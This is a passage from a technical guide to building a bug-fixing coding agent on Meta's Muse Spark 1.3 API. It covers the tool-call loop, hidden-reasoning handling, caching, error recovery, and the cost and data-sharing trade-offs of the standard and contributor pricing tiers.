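  }
}
```

The model receives this description but not the code behind it. If the description left out the limit of 50 matches, the model might treat a truncated list as complete. The code should enforce the rules that matter. `replace_text` rejects any edit to the `tests` folder, so the agent can't pass the new test by changing it. It also rejects an edit if the old text appears more than once in the file, because the program couldn't tell which one to replace.

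One of Meta's recipes, by De Paola and colleagues, describes a much freer agent. It runs in a disposable container and has only two tools, one that runs any shell command and one that writes a file. Muse Spark 1.1 fixed a bug from the SWE-bench benchmark this way, choosing all 48 commands itself and searching the project's Git history for the change that introduced the bug. The shop's agent couldn't search the history because none of its four tools reads it, but its limits are much easier to check.

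The main loop is short. In this simplified version, `client` is OpenAI's software library with Meta's address and key:

```python
new_items = [developer_message(RULES), user_message(bug_report)]
previous_id = None
outcome = "turn limit reached"

for turn in range(30):
    response = client.responses.create(
        model="muse-spark-1.3",
        reasoning={"effort": "high"},
        tools=TOOLS,
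        input=new_items,
        previous_response_id=previous_id)

    calls = [x for x in response.output if x.type == "function_call"]
    if not calls:
        fixed = files_changed() and tests_pass()
        outcome = "fixed" if fixed else "needs a person"
        break

    new_items = [result_item(c.call_id, run_tool(c)) for c in calls]
    previous_id = response.id
```

The first request contains the standing rules and the bug report. The rules go in a `developer` message, which takes precedence over a `user` message when the two conflict. The bug report goes in the `user` message because a customer may have written part of it.

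One full turn, in which the agent looks for code that uses the price function, goes as follows:

1. The program sends the result of the previous tool call and the ID of the previous response.
2. The API returns the model's hidden reasoning and a new tool call:

   ```json
   {"type": "function_call", "call_id": "call_4",
    "name": "search_code", "arguments": "{\"text\": \"parse_price(\"}"}
   ```

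3. The program reads the arguments, checks them and runs the search.
4. The program puts the matches into a result with the same call ID, ready for the next request:

   ```json
   {"type": "function_call_output", "call_id": "call_4",
    "output": "imports/supplier.py:41: price = parse_price(row[3])"}
   ```

The model then reads `supplier.py` and finds that the import calls the price function without specifying which country's number format to use. It requests an edit that passes in the format from the supplier's record, then requests a test run. When the tests pass, it writes a summary and makes no more tool calls.

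The program runs the tests again and checks that at least one file has changed, rather than relying on that summary. If both checks succeed, it saves the changes for a person to review. Otherwise, it gives the developer the model's last message, which may be a question or an explanation of why the agent is stuck.

Thirty turns should be plenty for a bug of this size. In one of Meta's recipes, Muse Spark 1.1 fixed all five bugs planted in a sample project in an average of 7.6 turns. Real Python's *Get Started With Meta Muse in Python* is a tutorial for readers who want to start with a single request and add tool calls later.

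### Carrying over hidden reasoning

The API can keep the model's reasoning from turn to turn without showing its text to the developer. In the loop above, Meta's servers store the reasoning, and `previous_response_id` identifies the conversation to continue.

The other way is to set `store` to false and request `reasoning.encrypted_content`. Each response then includes the reasoning in encrypted form, which the program can't read. The program saves it with the tool call and sends both back with the next request, so Meta's servers can make the reasoning available to the model again. *Meta Model API*, a guide to the Elixir library ReqLLM, describes this as the library's default, so reasoning remains available across tool calls without Meta storing the responses.

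An agent that uses Responses can still lose its reasoning between turns. *meta.ml*, the Meta adapter in the OCaml library chatoyant, turns off storage and sends no previous response ID. It also doesn't request encrypted reasoning unless the developer adds that field, and without it an agent would apparently start reasoning from scratch on every turn. To check any library, a developer can log one request from the middle of a job and look for either a previous response ID or an encrypted reasoning item.

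Developers can also request a readable summary of the reasoning. The summary is useful in logs, but sending it back to the model does not replace sending the encrypted reasoning.

### The settings that matter

Many published examples still use `muse-spark-1.1` or `muse-spark-1.2` as the model identifier, so anyone who copies one should change that line first. A program can request the list of available models from the API, but it shouldn't automatically use the first entry, because Meta lists the newest model first. Meta added Muse Wonder to the API in October (*Muse Wonder*, 2026), so a program that used the first entry would probably have switched models then.

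Muse Spark always reasons, so the reasoning level can't be "none". Meta's API returns an error for that value. The ReqLLM library changes it to "minimal", while the chatoyant library omits the setting, so the model uses its default. A developer who chose "none" to save money could get much more reasoning than expected.

"High" is a sensible starting level for the bug-fixing agent. *Meta*, OpenRouter's page on 1.3, lists Artificial Analysis results in which the model scored 33.3% on the difficult Terminal-Bench 4.0 at max, the top level, and 16.7% at xhigh. Max brought no gain on the easier version 2.1, so it makes sense to save it for jobs that fail at a lower level.

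Meta advises leaving `temperature`, which controls how random the model's choices are, at its default of 1.0 because it tuned Muse Spark for that setting. It recommends that developers who want a more predictable agent write clearer instructions instead of lowering the temperature.

With parallel tool calls, the model can request several actions in one response. This saves time when the agent needs to read three files. But if the model requests an edit and a test run together and the program starts both at once, the tests may run on the old code. To prevent this, the program can run the calls in order, or the developer can set `parallel_tool_calls` to false.

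In OpenAI's API, a developer can use `tool_choice` to force the model to call a particular tool. Meta's version is more limited. The chatoyant adapter, which its developer checked against Meta's documentation in August, allows only "auto", which leaves the choice to the model. EmpirioLabs' *Muse Spark 1.1 API*, a reseller's page, also lists "none". Neither setting lets a developer force the model to run the tests, which is another reason for the program to run them itself.

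Structured output makes the model's answer follow a JSON schema, a formal description of the fields an answer must contain. The shop could require a final report with a status, a cause and a list of changed files, so that its bug tracker could read the report automatically. The schema guarantees only the form of the answer, so a report with the status "fixed" can be valid and still be wrong. The setting is called `response_format` in OpenAI's Chat Completions format and `text.format` in its Responses format. Chat Completions returns an error if it receives `text.format`.

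Tool search is for agents with many tools. Normally, every tool's description takes up space in the context window on every turn. With tool search, the program leaves out most of the descriptions, and the model looks up the ones it needs. An agent with four tools doesn't need this, but one connected to all of a company's business software might. EmpirioLabs lists the feature for Responses requests.

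Search grounding lets the model search the web and cite what it finds. The developer adds `{"type": "web_search"}` to the tools in a Responses request. For the shop's agent, this would help if a new version of a library changed how it reads prices. Meta's servers run the search, so the shop's program can't approve a query before it runs. The results can also contain hidden instructions. An agent that works only on the shop's own code can work without search.

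### Ordering a prompt for caching

Before the model answers, it must process the whole input, including the rules, the tool descriptions and the conversation so far. With prompt caching, the server reuses that work when a new request begins with the same text as an earlier one. Mistral's *Prompt caching*, which describes Mistral's version rather than Meta's, says the shared text must be at the beginning of the prompt, and that even then reuse isn't guaranteed.

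Text that stays the same should therefore come first. Suppose the shop gives its agent 4,000 tokens of rules and tool descriptions, a 16,000-token guide to the repository and a 500-token bug report. If the report comes last, the server can reuse up to 20,000 of the 20,500 tokens from the cache for the next bug. If the report comes before the guide, the server has to process the guide again for every bug.

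Small differences near the start of the prompt can undo the benefit. A common one is a line such as "The time is 10:42:07" at the top of the rules, which can go at the end of the prompt instead. Another is a tool list whose order changes each time the program starts, so the tools should have a fixed order.

Within one job, caching works well as long as the program only adds to the end of the conversation. Meta suggests shortening a long conversation by either dropping the oldest messages as new ones arrive or occasionally compacting the history into a summary. A summary is usually better for an agent. If the program drops an old message on every turn, the text after the rules begins differently each time, and the server has to process nearly all of it again. With a summary, the server does this extra processing only when the history is compacted.

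The API's `prompt_cache_retention` setting accepts `in_memory` or `24h`, but Meta treats the value as a hint and decides how long to keep the cached text. In late November, Vercel showed a cache-hit rate of 39% for Muse Spark 1.3. Vercel's customers probably send many single questions with nothing to reuse, so an agent with well-ordered prompts should get a higher rate.

### Splitting work among agents

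One of Meta's recipes sets up a product team in which Muse Spark plays all four roles: product manager, backend developer, frontend developer and technical writer. The team turns a one-line idea into a working app and the text for its launch. The agents communicate only through comments on a shared task board. A task starts when the tasks it depends on are complete, so no agent has to keep checking whether it can begin. The board also records every decision.

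The product manager settles disagreements and can ask the user questions, but it has no terminal, so it can't do the developers' work. De Paola and colleagues say it can't access files either, but their sample configuration gives it the `file` tool. Anyone who copies the recipe should check which tools each role actually has, because a role's description doesn't restrict its access.

Separate roles make sense when the parts of a job need different tools or permissions. They are less useful for catching mistakes, because all four agents use the same model and may miss the same ones. One agent is enough for the desk's price.

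Meta's agent fan-out recipe uses worktrees, as Muse Code does, but an API customer has to create and merge them in their own program.

### Working from a screen

Meta's computer-use recipe gives the model a Linux desktop and asks it in plain language to find the Minesweeper game, open it and play. The program takes a screenshot and sends it to the model, which replies with a mouse or keyboard action. The program carries out the action, then repeats the process with a new screenshot. The desktop runs in a disposable sandbox, away from the developer's own computer.

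The same approach works for any program with a graphical interface, including old business software that has no API. It is slower than an ordinary tool call and gives the model more chances to make mistakes. The OSWorld results suggest that Muse Spark 1.3 is better suited to work where a wrong click does no harm.

Screenshots can also help with ordinary programming. In another of Meta's recipes, the agent receives a screenshot of a web page whose footer overlaps the content. It uses the screenshot to work out which part of the code to open, fixes the fault and finds a second instance of the mistake. The shop's agent could similarly check its repair by opening the desk's page in a test browser and reading the price.

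### Access through OpenRouter and similar services

OpenRouter and Vercel both use the identifier `meta/muse-spark-1.3` for Muse Spark 1.3. Such services make it easy to compare models, because changing the identifier is often enough to try another one. Using one also means that another company handles the shop's code.

Services like OpenRouter often promise to send a request to another provider if one fails. OpenRouter lists only one provider for 1.3, so an outage at Meta would affect OpenRouter's customers too.

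A service may also translate settings. Anthropic-style programs often set the amount of reasoning as a number of tokens, which Meta's API doesn't accept, so Vercel converts the number to one of the reasoning levels. Vercel's own setting only goes up to xhigh, so a developer who needs max should check that the service can pass it on. Repeating the test for hidden reasoning is also worthwhile, because each extra layer of software can lose the reasoning.

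In October, OpenRouter reported that 99.54% of requests to 1.3 had succeeded over the previous three days. At that rate, an agent job with 50 requests would have about a 21% chance of at least one failure if failures were independent. Failures tend to come in clusters, so fewer jobs would be affected, but an agent that can't recover from a failed request will still break regularly.

### When the loop goes wrong

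An agent that can't find what it is looking for may keep searching with slightly different words. The limit of 30 turns eventually stops this, but better search results can often prevent it. If `search_code` returns nothing, the model can't tell whether the text is missing or the tool is broken. A result such as "No matches in 412 files" shows that the search ran and found nothing. The program can also detect when the model repeats an identical call and reply that the result hasn't changed.

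The model writes tool arguments as text, so they can be malformed or contain mistakes such as a misspelled file name. The program should check them and return any error as the tool's result, such as "There is no file called `import/supplier.py`", so that the model can correct itself. If the program crashes instead, the whole job is lost.

While testing his plugin for Meta's API, Willison (2026) found a bug in which a tool call with empty arguments could cause a JSON error from some providers. The shop's `run_tests` tool takes no arguments. Because empty text isn't valid JSON, the program should use an empty object, `{}`, for the tool's arguments.

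A low output limit can also leave a tool call incomplete. Reasoning counts towards the limit, so the model may use most of it before writing the arguments. The input and the requested output must fit into the context window together, so setting the limit as high as possible doesn't work either. Meta's sample configuration for coding agents allows 131,072 tokens of output, which leaves plenty of room for both.

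Agents can lose their instructions as well as their reasoning. Some programs put standing rules in a separate `instructions` field. OpenAI's version of Responses doesn't carry that field over when a request continues from a previous response, according to the company's reference. Meta's version may behave the same way, in which case the agent would receive the rules only on its first turn. The loop above avoids this by putting the rules in a `developer` message, which is part of the conversation.

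With Chat Completions, the program also has to return one result for every tool call before the model's next turn. If the model requests three files and the program returns two, Meta rejects the next request with error 400. The same error can occur when a program shortens the history and removes a tool call but leaves its result. Error 400 means the request needs fixing, so sending it again unchanged won't help.

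Error 429 means the customer has reached a rate limit. At launch, LiteLLM listed limits of 3,000 requests a minute on the standard tier and 100 on the contributor tier. An agent that makes a request every six seconds uses ten a minute, so ten such agents would reach the contributor limit and 300 would reach the standard one. The limits apply to the whole team, so creating more API keys doesn't help, and an overnight job can use up the allowance that a colleague's program needs.

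After a 429 error, the program should wait longer before each retry, for example one second, then two, then four. It should also add a small random delay to each wait. Otherwise, 20 agents that reach the rate limit together will all retry at the same time and reach it again.

Long answers can time out with error 504. OpenRouter measured 1.3 at 73 tokens a second, and at that speed 30,000 tokens of reasoning would take almost seven minutes. Meta's time limit doesn't apply to streaming, in which the API sends the answer piece by piece, so an agent that reasons at length should use streaming. The program must then wait for the whole tool call to arrive before acting on it, because part of a file path may be a valid path to something else.

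Repeating a request to the model is fairly safe because the model only proposes actions, but carrying out an action twice may not be, as with the shop's database script in Muse Code. For example, if the agent can also post comments on a bug report and the program crashes after posting one but before saving the result, it may post the comment again when it restarts.

The program can prevent this by recording each call ID before it acts and checking the record after a restart. But if it asks the model for a new response, the same comment will have a different call ID. A key made from the job and the action, such as `bug-311-comment`, works in both cases. If the record doesn't show whether the comment went through, the program should check the bug report before posting again.

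## Choosing a price tier and working out the cost

The shop's bug-fixing agent can make up to thirty requests for one job, and Meta charges for the tokens in every one. The price depends on whether the tokens are new input, cached input or output, and on whether the customer lets Meta train on them. Meta lists these prices for Muse Spark 1.3, in US dollars per million tokens:

| | Standard | Contributor | Times cheaper on contributor |
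|---|---|---|---|
| New input | $1.25 | $0.10 | 12.5 |
| Cached input | $0.15 | $0.002 | 75 |
| Output, including reasoning | $4.25 | $0.20 | 21 |

The standard prices haven't changed since Meta opened the API in July. *Meta Sparks A Price War* gives the same three figures for version 1.1. On 6 October, eesel's *Meta Muse Spark 1.1 pricing* (2026) found versions 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 all at that rate, so switching to an older version doesn't lower the price per token. In late November, Artificial Analysis still listed the same input and output prices for 1.3.

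The contributor tier began in August with version 1.2, at the prices MacRumors reported in *Meta's New Mac Coding Agent Costs Up to 20x Less* (2026). According to eesel, the prices were the same on 6 October. LiteLLM noted that Meta gave no end date for the discount when it released 1.3, but that doesn't guarantee the discount will last.

Web search costs another $2.50 per 1,000 queries on either tier. *Meta Muse Spark 1.2 pricing* (Kharisma, 2026) reports no surcharge for long prompts, no fee for storing text in the cache and no discount for batch processing. Images, video and PDFs count as input tokens.

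### The cost of one session

The cost of a session in dollars is:

(new input × its price + cached input × its price + output × its price) ÷ 1,000,000

Suppose a developer spends about an hour with the agent on a difficult bug, and the session uses 400,000 tokens of new input, 1.6 million of cached input and 60,000 of output.

| | Tokens | Standard | Contributor |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 400,000 | $0.500 | $0.040 |
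| Cached input | 1,600,000 | $0.240 | $0.003 |
| Output | 60,000 | $0.255 | $0.012 |
| Total | 2,060,000 | $0.995 | $0.055 |

The session costs about $1.00 on the standard tier and $0.06 on the contributor tier. If none of the two million input tokens came from the cache, the standard price would rise to about $2.76.

The cache served 80% of the input in this example. If it served 39%, the share Vercel showed across its customers, the same session would cost about $1.90. A developer whose bills seem too high should check the share of cached input before trying a cheaper model, because a changing line near the start of the prompt could be doubling the cost.

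Artificial Analysis also publishes a "blended" price for each model, which is $0.78 per million tokens for Muse Spark 1.3. It assumes seven cached tokens and two new input tokens for every output token. At that price, this session would cost $1.61, which is about 60% too high because output makes up only 3% of the session's tokens. Blended prices are convenient for ranking models but can be very inaccurate for agent work.

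To estimate a job's cost in advance, a developer needs to know roughly how many tokens a file contains. According to Meta's documentation, English text has about three to four characters per token, and code often uses more tokens for the same length. A file with 1,000 lines of 40 characters would therefore be at least 10,000 tokens and would cost about a cent the first time the agent reads it on the standard tier.

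### Why long sessions are mostly repeated input

Each request includes the conversation so far, so the fortieth request contains the developer's instructions, every file the agent has read and the results of earlier tests.

Even a very short session starts with a lot of text. *Meta Muse Code pricing* (Nugraha, 2026) cites a developer who typed "hi" into Muse Code on launch day and used 20,400 tokens. Most of those tokens were presumably Muse Code's own instructions and tool descriptions.

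Suppose a session starts with 20,000 tokens and each turn adds 2,000. The first request contains 20,000 tokens, the second 22,000 and the fortieth 98,000. In general, *n* turns use 20,000*n* + 2,000 × *n*(*n* − 1)/2 input tokens, which comes to 2.36 million for 40 turns. Only 98,000 of those tokens, or 4%, are new, and the rest repeat earlier requests.

The second part of the formula grows with the square of the number of turns. An 80-turn session uses 7.92 million input tokens, more than three times as many as a 40-turn session. Two 40-turn sessions would use 4.72 million. Opening a new session with `/new` is therefore cheaper when the developer moves on to an unrelated task. If the next task depends on the earlier work, `/compact` shortens the history without losing all of it.

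Caching makes the repetition much cheaper, but the cost still adds up. On the standard tier, a 2,000-token file costs a quarter of a cent the first time the model reads it and about an eighth of that on each later turn. By the ninth repeat, the repeats together have cost more than the first read. That is a good reason for a tool to return the 50 relevant lines of a test log instead of all 5,000.

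Whether most of the bill is for rereading the conversation or for output depends on the session. Nugraha argues that it is for rereading in any session long enough to be useful. That would be true of the 80-turn example if the agent also produced 1,500 tokens of output per turn, since cached input would account for $1.16 of a $1.89 bill, even with perfect caching. In Artificial Analysis' August tests of version 1.2, however, output made up 63% of the cost and cached input only 21%, based on costs that Kharisma reports. Judging from those costs and Meta's prices, about 92% of the input came from the cache. The tests include hard questions that need a lot of reasoning and few turns, so a developer should look at a few real sessions before deciding whether to shorten the history or lower the reasoning level.

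Muse Code can also use more input tokens by running several agents. Each subagent has its own history, so six subagents that each start with 20,000 tokens use 120,000 before doing any work. That costs $0.15 on the standard tier if none of it is cached. In August, the default limit on subagents running at once was roughly the number of processor cores minus two, with a minimum of 2 and a maximum of 16. A developer who moves to a computer with more cores could therefore incur charges faster, though the total depends on how many subagents the job needs.

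Three of Muse Code's background agents also ran by default to recall memories, recall skills and keep track of the goal, and each made its own requests. Developers can turn them off under `runtime_capabilities` in `settings.json`. Turning them off seems sensible for a ten-minute repair, but on an overnight job, an agent that loses track of its goal may waste far more than the background agents cost.

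### Why the same token price can mean a dearer task

The cost of a task depends on Meta's price per token and the number of tokens the task takes, which is largely determined by the model. A new version can therefore cost more to use even if Meta's prices stay the same.

Artificial Analysis measured an average cost per task of $0.29 for version 1.1 and $0.40 for version 1.2, a rise of 37%, according to Kharisma. Both versions ran the same nine tests, but the total cost rose by only 17%, from $547 to $639, presumably because the average per task gives some tests more weight than others.

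Cached input accounted for $65 of the $92 increase in the total and longer answers for $26, while spending on reasoning fell by $21. Kharisma concludes that 1.2 "does not think harder than 1.1, it writes longer". The averages per task support this less clearly, because reasoning grew by 16% while answers grew by 78%, from about 7,200 tokens to 12,900. Longer answers also add to the cost of every later turn, because they stay in the history. An instruction to keep messages short between tool calls can therefore reduce input costs as well as output costs.

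Artificial Analysis found that the average cost per task rose again from 1.2 to 1.3, mainly because agent tasks used more input. The $0.40 for 1.2 is a fair baseline because it comes from the version of the tests that Artificial Analysis was using when Meta released 1.3. Kharisma took it from the leaderboard on 17 August, between the revisions of 6 August and 4 September.

Meta's engineers, by contrast, found that 1.3 used about 25% fewer tokens per task. If the reduction applied equally to every kind of token, the $1.00 session would cost $0.75. Both findings can be true because the tasks were different. A team moving from 1.2 to 1.3 could spend less or more, and it can't work out which from the price list.

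In late November, Artificial Analysis reported an average cost of $2.39 per task for 1.3 at max. That is six times the figure for 1.2, but the two aren't directly comparable because the later tests were harder and mostly new, and max uses more reasoning than xhigh. Still, 1.3 uses a lot of tokens for a model of its price. It produced 123 million output tokens in those tests, against a median of 65 million for comparable models.

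The easiest way to control the cost is to change the reasoning level. In August, Muse Code used xhigh by default, and Nugraha suggests trying medium first. If 40,000 of the 60,000 output tokens in the worked session were reasoning and a lower level halved that, the developer would save about $0.09, or 9%. That saving is worthwhile on routine edits, but on a hard bug, a single failed attempt would cost more than the developer would save over ten such sessions.

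Muse Code also has an "ultra" level. In August, it kept the model's thinking at xhigh, despite the name, and made Muse Code delegate more work to other agents, so it could raise the bill without improving any single answer.

### How cheap it is next to its rivals

Zuckerberg's description, "almost too cheap to meter", was easier to defend for token prices than for the cost of whole tasks. Muse Spark 1.3's token prices were well below the late November medians for comparable models, which were $2.00 for input and $10.00 for output. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, a much stronger model, costs $8 for input and $40 for output, according to Willison.

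Willison also points out that comparing prices per token no longer makes much sense, since models can use very different numbers of tokens to solve the same problem. Cost per task is a better measure. These are some of the August figures from Artificial Analysis that Kharisma collected:

| Model | Intelligence Index | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (max) | 63 | $2.34 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (max) | 61 | $1.23 |
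| Muse Spark 1.2 (xhigh) | 57 | $0.40 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (max) | 57 | $0.51 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash (high) | 56 | $0.40 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (max) | 52 | $0.05 |

Muse Spark 1.2 was very good value for its score. Opus 5 cost almost six times as much per task, and no model with a similar score cost less than Muse Spark. But Luna cost an eighth as much as Muse Spark and scored about four points lower, so a company that could accept slightly weaker results already had a much cheaper choice four weeks before Zuckerberg made his claim.

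By November, Meta had released a small model called Muse Ember, which scored about 36 at max and cost $0.14 per task, according to the Artificial Analysis charts in Willison's post. Muse Spark 1.3 scored 37 and cost $2.39. If both results come from the same version of the index, 1.3 costs 17 times as much for about one extra point.

Muse Spark 1.3 is inexpensive on the standard tier, but its use is well worth metering. A company that runs 1,000 sessions a day like the one above would pay about $1,000 a day. The same work would cost about $55 a day on the contributor tier, which is closer to Zuckerberg's description, but the customer also provides data in exchange for the lower price.

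Even that discount is less unusual than it was in August. Muse Ember, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 all have ordinary list prices of $0.10 for input and $0.50 for output on shorter prompts. With the same number of tokens, the worked session would cost about $0.08 on Ember, compared with $0.06 on Muse Spark 1.3's contributor tier. All three models charge more once a prompt passes a threshold (200,000 tokens for Ember), while Muse Spark's price stays flat, so the contributor tier has a larger advantage for work with very long histories.

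### What Meta receives on the contributor tier

Contributors let Meta train on their prompts and completions. With a coding agent, the prompts include what the developer types, the files the agent has opened and the output of its commands, and the completions include the code it writes. Vercel warns that an agent may also read neighbouring folders, so Meta can receive things the developer never meant to send.

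Meta's terms cover the whole exchange, though news reports didn't always make this clear. Siegler's *If You're Not Paying for the Tokens* quotes a Wall Street Journal article that describes contributors as agreeing to "provide feedback", which could suggest ratings or bug reports.

These exchanges are valuable because they include results. Kilo's *Meta Will Cut Your Token Bill 20x. The Price Is Your Prompts* (2026) explains that a coding session shows whether the program compiled, its tests passed and the developer accepted the change. From the shop's bug fix, Meta would receive a real problem, a failed first attempt, the error message and a working repair. Rejection sampling needs this kind of record, and Meta wouldn't have to invent the task.

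Mario Zechner, who develops the open-source coding agent Pi, goes further. According to InternetUA's *Дані користувачів замість повної оплати* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on TechCrunch's coverage, he attributes the big improvement in coding agents between April and October 2025 to Anthropic saving Claude Code sessions by default and training on them. He offers no measurements to support this, and better models and harnesses arrived in the same months. But if he is right, that would explain why Meta is willing to give up about 95% of its price.

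On the standard tier, Meta promises only that it won't train on the customer's content. Zero data retention, which means the provider keeps none of the content after answering, is a separate promise. Meta began accepting requests for it through its sales team in August, and Nugraha found no published price. A company whose contracts forbid suppliers to keep copies of its code would need zero data retention as well as the standard tier.

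Setting `store` to false in the API isn't a substitute. It prevents anyone from fetching the response later, but Kharisma quotes Meta as saying that it "does not disable caching". Some developers received $20 in free credits when Meta released version 1.1, and one later noticed new small print that allowed Meta to use content for product improvement while the credits lasted. Someone who pays for the standard model with these credits may therefore not get the standard tier's usual protection, so the terms of any free credits need checking.

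The contributor tier also has lower limits. It allows 100 requests and three million tokens a minute, while the standard tier allows 3,000 requests and four million tokens. The token limit matters more for requests with long histories. The average request in the 40-turn session above contains 59,000 tokens. If cached tokens count towards the limit, a team could make about 50 such requests a minute on the contributor tier and 67 on the standard tier. The standard tier allows 30 times as many requests only when they are very short.

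Access is also less certain. Nugraha cites a developer who lost access to the contributor model without warning, for "policy violations", while working on a data science project and security research. A team that depends on the tier should be ready to pay the standard price at short notice, which is 18 times as much for the worked session.

### Finding out which tier Muse Code is using

Accounts differ on which tier was Muse Code's default in August. Nugraha found that Meta listed `muse-spark-1.2`, the standard model, as the default on its configuration page, but wrote in its launch post that Muse Code "starts on a contributor tier". Campbell reported that standard pricing was the default. Verdent's *What Is Muse Code* (2026) cites early users who found themselves on the contributor tier after installing Muse Code.

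Muse Code showed the developer who typed "hi" a cost of $0.02 for 20,400 tokens. This is a small piece of evidence for the standard price, since the same tokens would have cost about a fifth of a cent on the contributor tier. Verdent reports that Meta offered the contributor tier only in "select countries", so the default may have varied by location, which would explain the conflict.

By October, Amplifying had found that Muse Code subscriptions have Contributor mode on by default, though customers can turn it off. Turning it off keeps only future content out of training, so a developer who opens a client's repository before changing the setting has already given Meta permission to use that session.

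People who pay by the token can use `/models` in Muse Code to see and change the model, though Meta's launch post called the command `/model`. The model name should be `muse-spark-1.3`, without "contributor" at the end. This check is worth repeating after an update or on a new computer.

Meta's API can also list the models a team is allowed to use. If the contributor model isn't in the list, the tier probably isn't available to that team. To rule out using the contributor tier by mistake, a company could send all its requests through its own server and have that server reject any model name ending in "-contributor".

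Wang told Axios in early September that a "meaningful double digit" percentage of coders were choosing the contributor tier. This was before the subscriptions appeared in Amplifying's October review. Given the confusion over defaults, the figure may include people whom Muse Code put on the tier automatically. The share of coders could also be quite different from the share of code, since a few companies on the standard tier may send more code than thousands of hobbyists.

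### The case for the bargain and the case against it

Supporters like that Meta states the exchange openly. One Hacker News commenter called it "one of the most honest offers ever made by a corporation". Kilo, which sells access to competing models, also sees nothing underhand in an offer that Meta discloses and developers opt into. That description is fair when a developer selects the contributor model by name, but it fits less well where Contributor mode is already on.

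The cheaper tier is clearly a good deal for some work, such as improving an open-source library. The developer pays about a twentieth of the standard price, and Meta gets code that anyone can already download, along with a record of how the developer worked on it. Vercel recommends this tier for public, synthetic or permissively licensed material and for anything the owner has approved for sharing. It recommends the standard tier for client repositories, personal data, secrets and unreleased product plans.

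The main objection to the contributor tier is that the person who gets the discount often doesn't own the code. Suppose a freelancer runs 100 sessions a month like the one above while working on the shop's software. The freelancer saves about $94 a month. The shop gets none of that money, but its supplier prices, discount rules and perhaps some customer records go into Meta's training data. If the freelancer has signed a confidentiality agreement, sending Meta this information may also breach it.

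Similarly, a programmer trying to keep the team's bill down usually can't decide to share the company's code, because that decision belongs to the company. $94 a month is small compared with a programmer's salary, so the decision shouldn't be hard for a company with anything to protect. It is harder for a student, or for a start-up running thousands of automated sessions a day.

The harm from sharing code is hard to estimate. Models sometimes reproduce rare text from their training data, so a distinctive piece of code or a password could appear in someone else's session. This is unlikely for any one repository. But a customer can't easily undo the sharing, since removing one company's code from a trained model is much harder than deleting a file. Passwords shouldn't be within the agent's reach on either tier.

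Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that large companies choose more expensive business plans to protect their data. He thinks Meta's offer may make them decide more carefully what is really confidential, according to InternetUA. The shop could do this by separating its code, since its colour-picker component might be harmless to share but its discount rules are not. It would have to keep the discount rules out of the colour picker's folder, because an agent working there can read them.

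Other critics, commenting on Hacker News, argued that Meta would train on everything whichever tier a customer paid for. Willison replied sarcastically that Meta would then have to publish two policies while knowingly breaking one. He is right that this would be a serious breach of contract, and there is no evidence of it. But customers can't inspect Meta's training data, so they have to trust it to keep its promise. Shopifreaks' *Meta discounts Muse Spark by about 95%* (2026) reports that Meta didn't answer TechCrunch's questions about the contributor tier.

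Paying for the standard tier for safety makes little sense for someone who believes Meta would break its promise. They could instead use Muse Spark Open, which is close to version 1.2. In mid-October, five other companies hosted it for customers at $1.25 for input and $4.25 for output, according to ModelIndex.ai's *Muse Spark Open* (2026). One of them, Nebius, listed no lower price for cached input, so the worked session could cost $2.76 there instead of $1.00. The code would go to the hosting company, whose terms would then matter.

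A few developers objected to the size of the discount rather than to trading data for it. Tunguz's *The Ads Model Reimagines AI APIs* treats the gap between the tiers as the price of privacy, and Kilo calculates that Meta is paying about $1.15 per million input tokens for the data. One commenter thought that was too little. Another pointed out that some companies hosting the Chinese model DeepSeek charged the same or less and kept no data. Customers who need a cheap model, but not this particular one, may not have to give up their data.

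### Limiting what a job can spend

In August, Meta offered no hard limit on spending. Nugraha cites a developer who entered a credit card, found that Meta would only send an email alert, and decided the product was too risky. Claude Code, Codex and Cursor all let customers set a limit that stops further use. Meta may have added a hard limit since, so the billing page is worth checking before a large job.

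Meta charges the customer's card when their balance reaches the "payment threshold" described on its billing page. The threshold is not a spending limit, so the agent keeps working after the charge. It can rise as the customer makes successful payments. Meta charges any remaining balance on the first of the month.

An API customer can build a spending limit into their program. Each response includes its token usage, so the program can apply the cost formula after every turn, add the result to a running total and stop at, say, $5. Agents running at the same time need to share one total, because ten agents with separate $5 limits can spend $50.

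The program can also calculate the maximum cost before it starts. Suppose it compacts the history before a request exceeds 200,000 tokens and limits output to 20,000 tokens per request. Without caching, each request costs at most $0.25 for input and $0.085 for output on the standard tier. Thirty turns therefore cost at most about $10, plus any web searches and the requests that do the compacting. Without the limit on history, a single request that nearly fills the context window could cost more than $1.

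Muse Code's `--max-model-steps` flag limits the number of steps in an unattended run, but a step late in a long job costs far more than an early one. In the example that starts with 20,000 tokens and adds 2,000 per turn, the eightieth request has about nine times as much input as the first. A cap of 200 steps therefore gives only a rough idea of the maximum cost. Interactive sessions don't have this cap, so the developer has to watch the usage page.

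Meta also didn't say what a normal month costs. Anthropic's published estimate for Claude Code is $13 per developer per active day, or $150 to $250 a month. A developer who ran five sessions like the worked example on each of 20 days would pay about $100 a month on Muse Spark's standard tier. One Muse Code user reported spending slightly over $1 in less than an hour, apparently on the contributor tier. Spending that much on that tier would take about 18 sessions like the worked example, so the user was either running many agents at once or paying the standard price without realising it.

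### Subscriptions to Muse Code

By October, developers could subscribe to Muse Code instead of paying for each token. Amplifying lists four levels:

| Subscription | Prompts per five hours |
|---|---|
| Everyday Usage | 10–50 |
| High Usage | 5 times Everyday, or about 50–250 |
| Power Usage | 20 times Everyday, or about 200–1,000 |
| Maximum Usage | 80 times Everyday, or about 800–4,000 |

Prices vary by region, and Meta shows them at sign-up. The top two tiers also include Muse Wonder Full, a version of Meta's newer and more expensive model. The wide ranges suggest that a long job uses more of the allowance than a quick question, so a developer who asks the agent to change forty files should expect usage limits nearer the low end of the range.

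A subscription provides the missing spending limit. A customer who uses up the allowance has to either upgrade or wait for it to reset, so a runaway agent can waste an afternoon's allowance but can't produce a surprising bill. The subscription doesn't cover the API, so a developer who also uses an API key pays for that separately, without this protection.

Whether a subscription saves money depends on what the developer would otherwise pay. A hypothetical $20 monthly subscription would pay for itself after about 20 of the worked sessions in a month at standard prices, or more than 360 at contributor prices. Subscriptions have Contributor mode on by default, so the contributor figure applies to subscribers who leave it on. Those with private code should turn it off and use the standard figure, after checking that the allowance stays the same.

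## Testing the model on one's own code and choosing among alternatives

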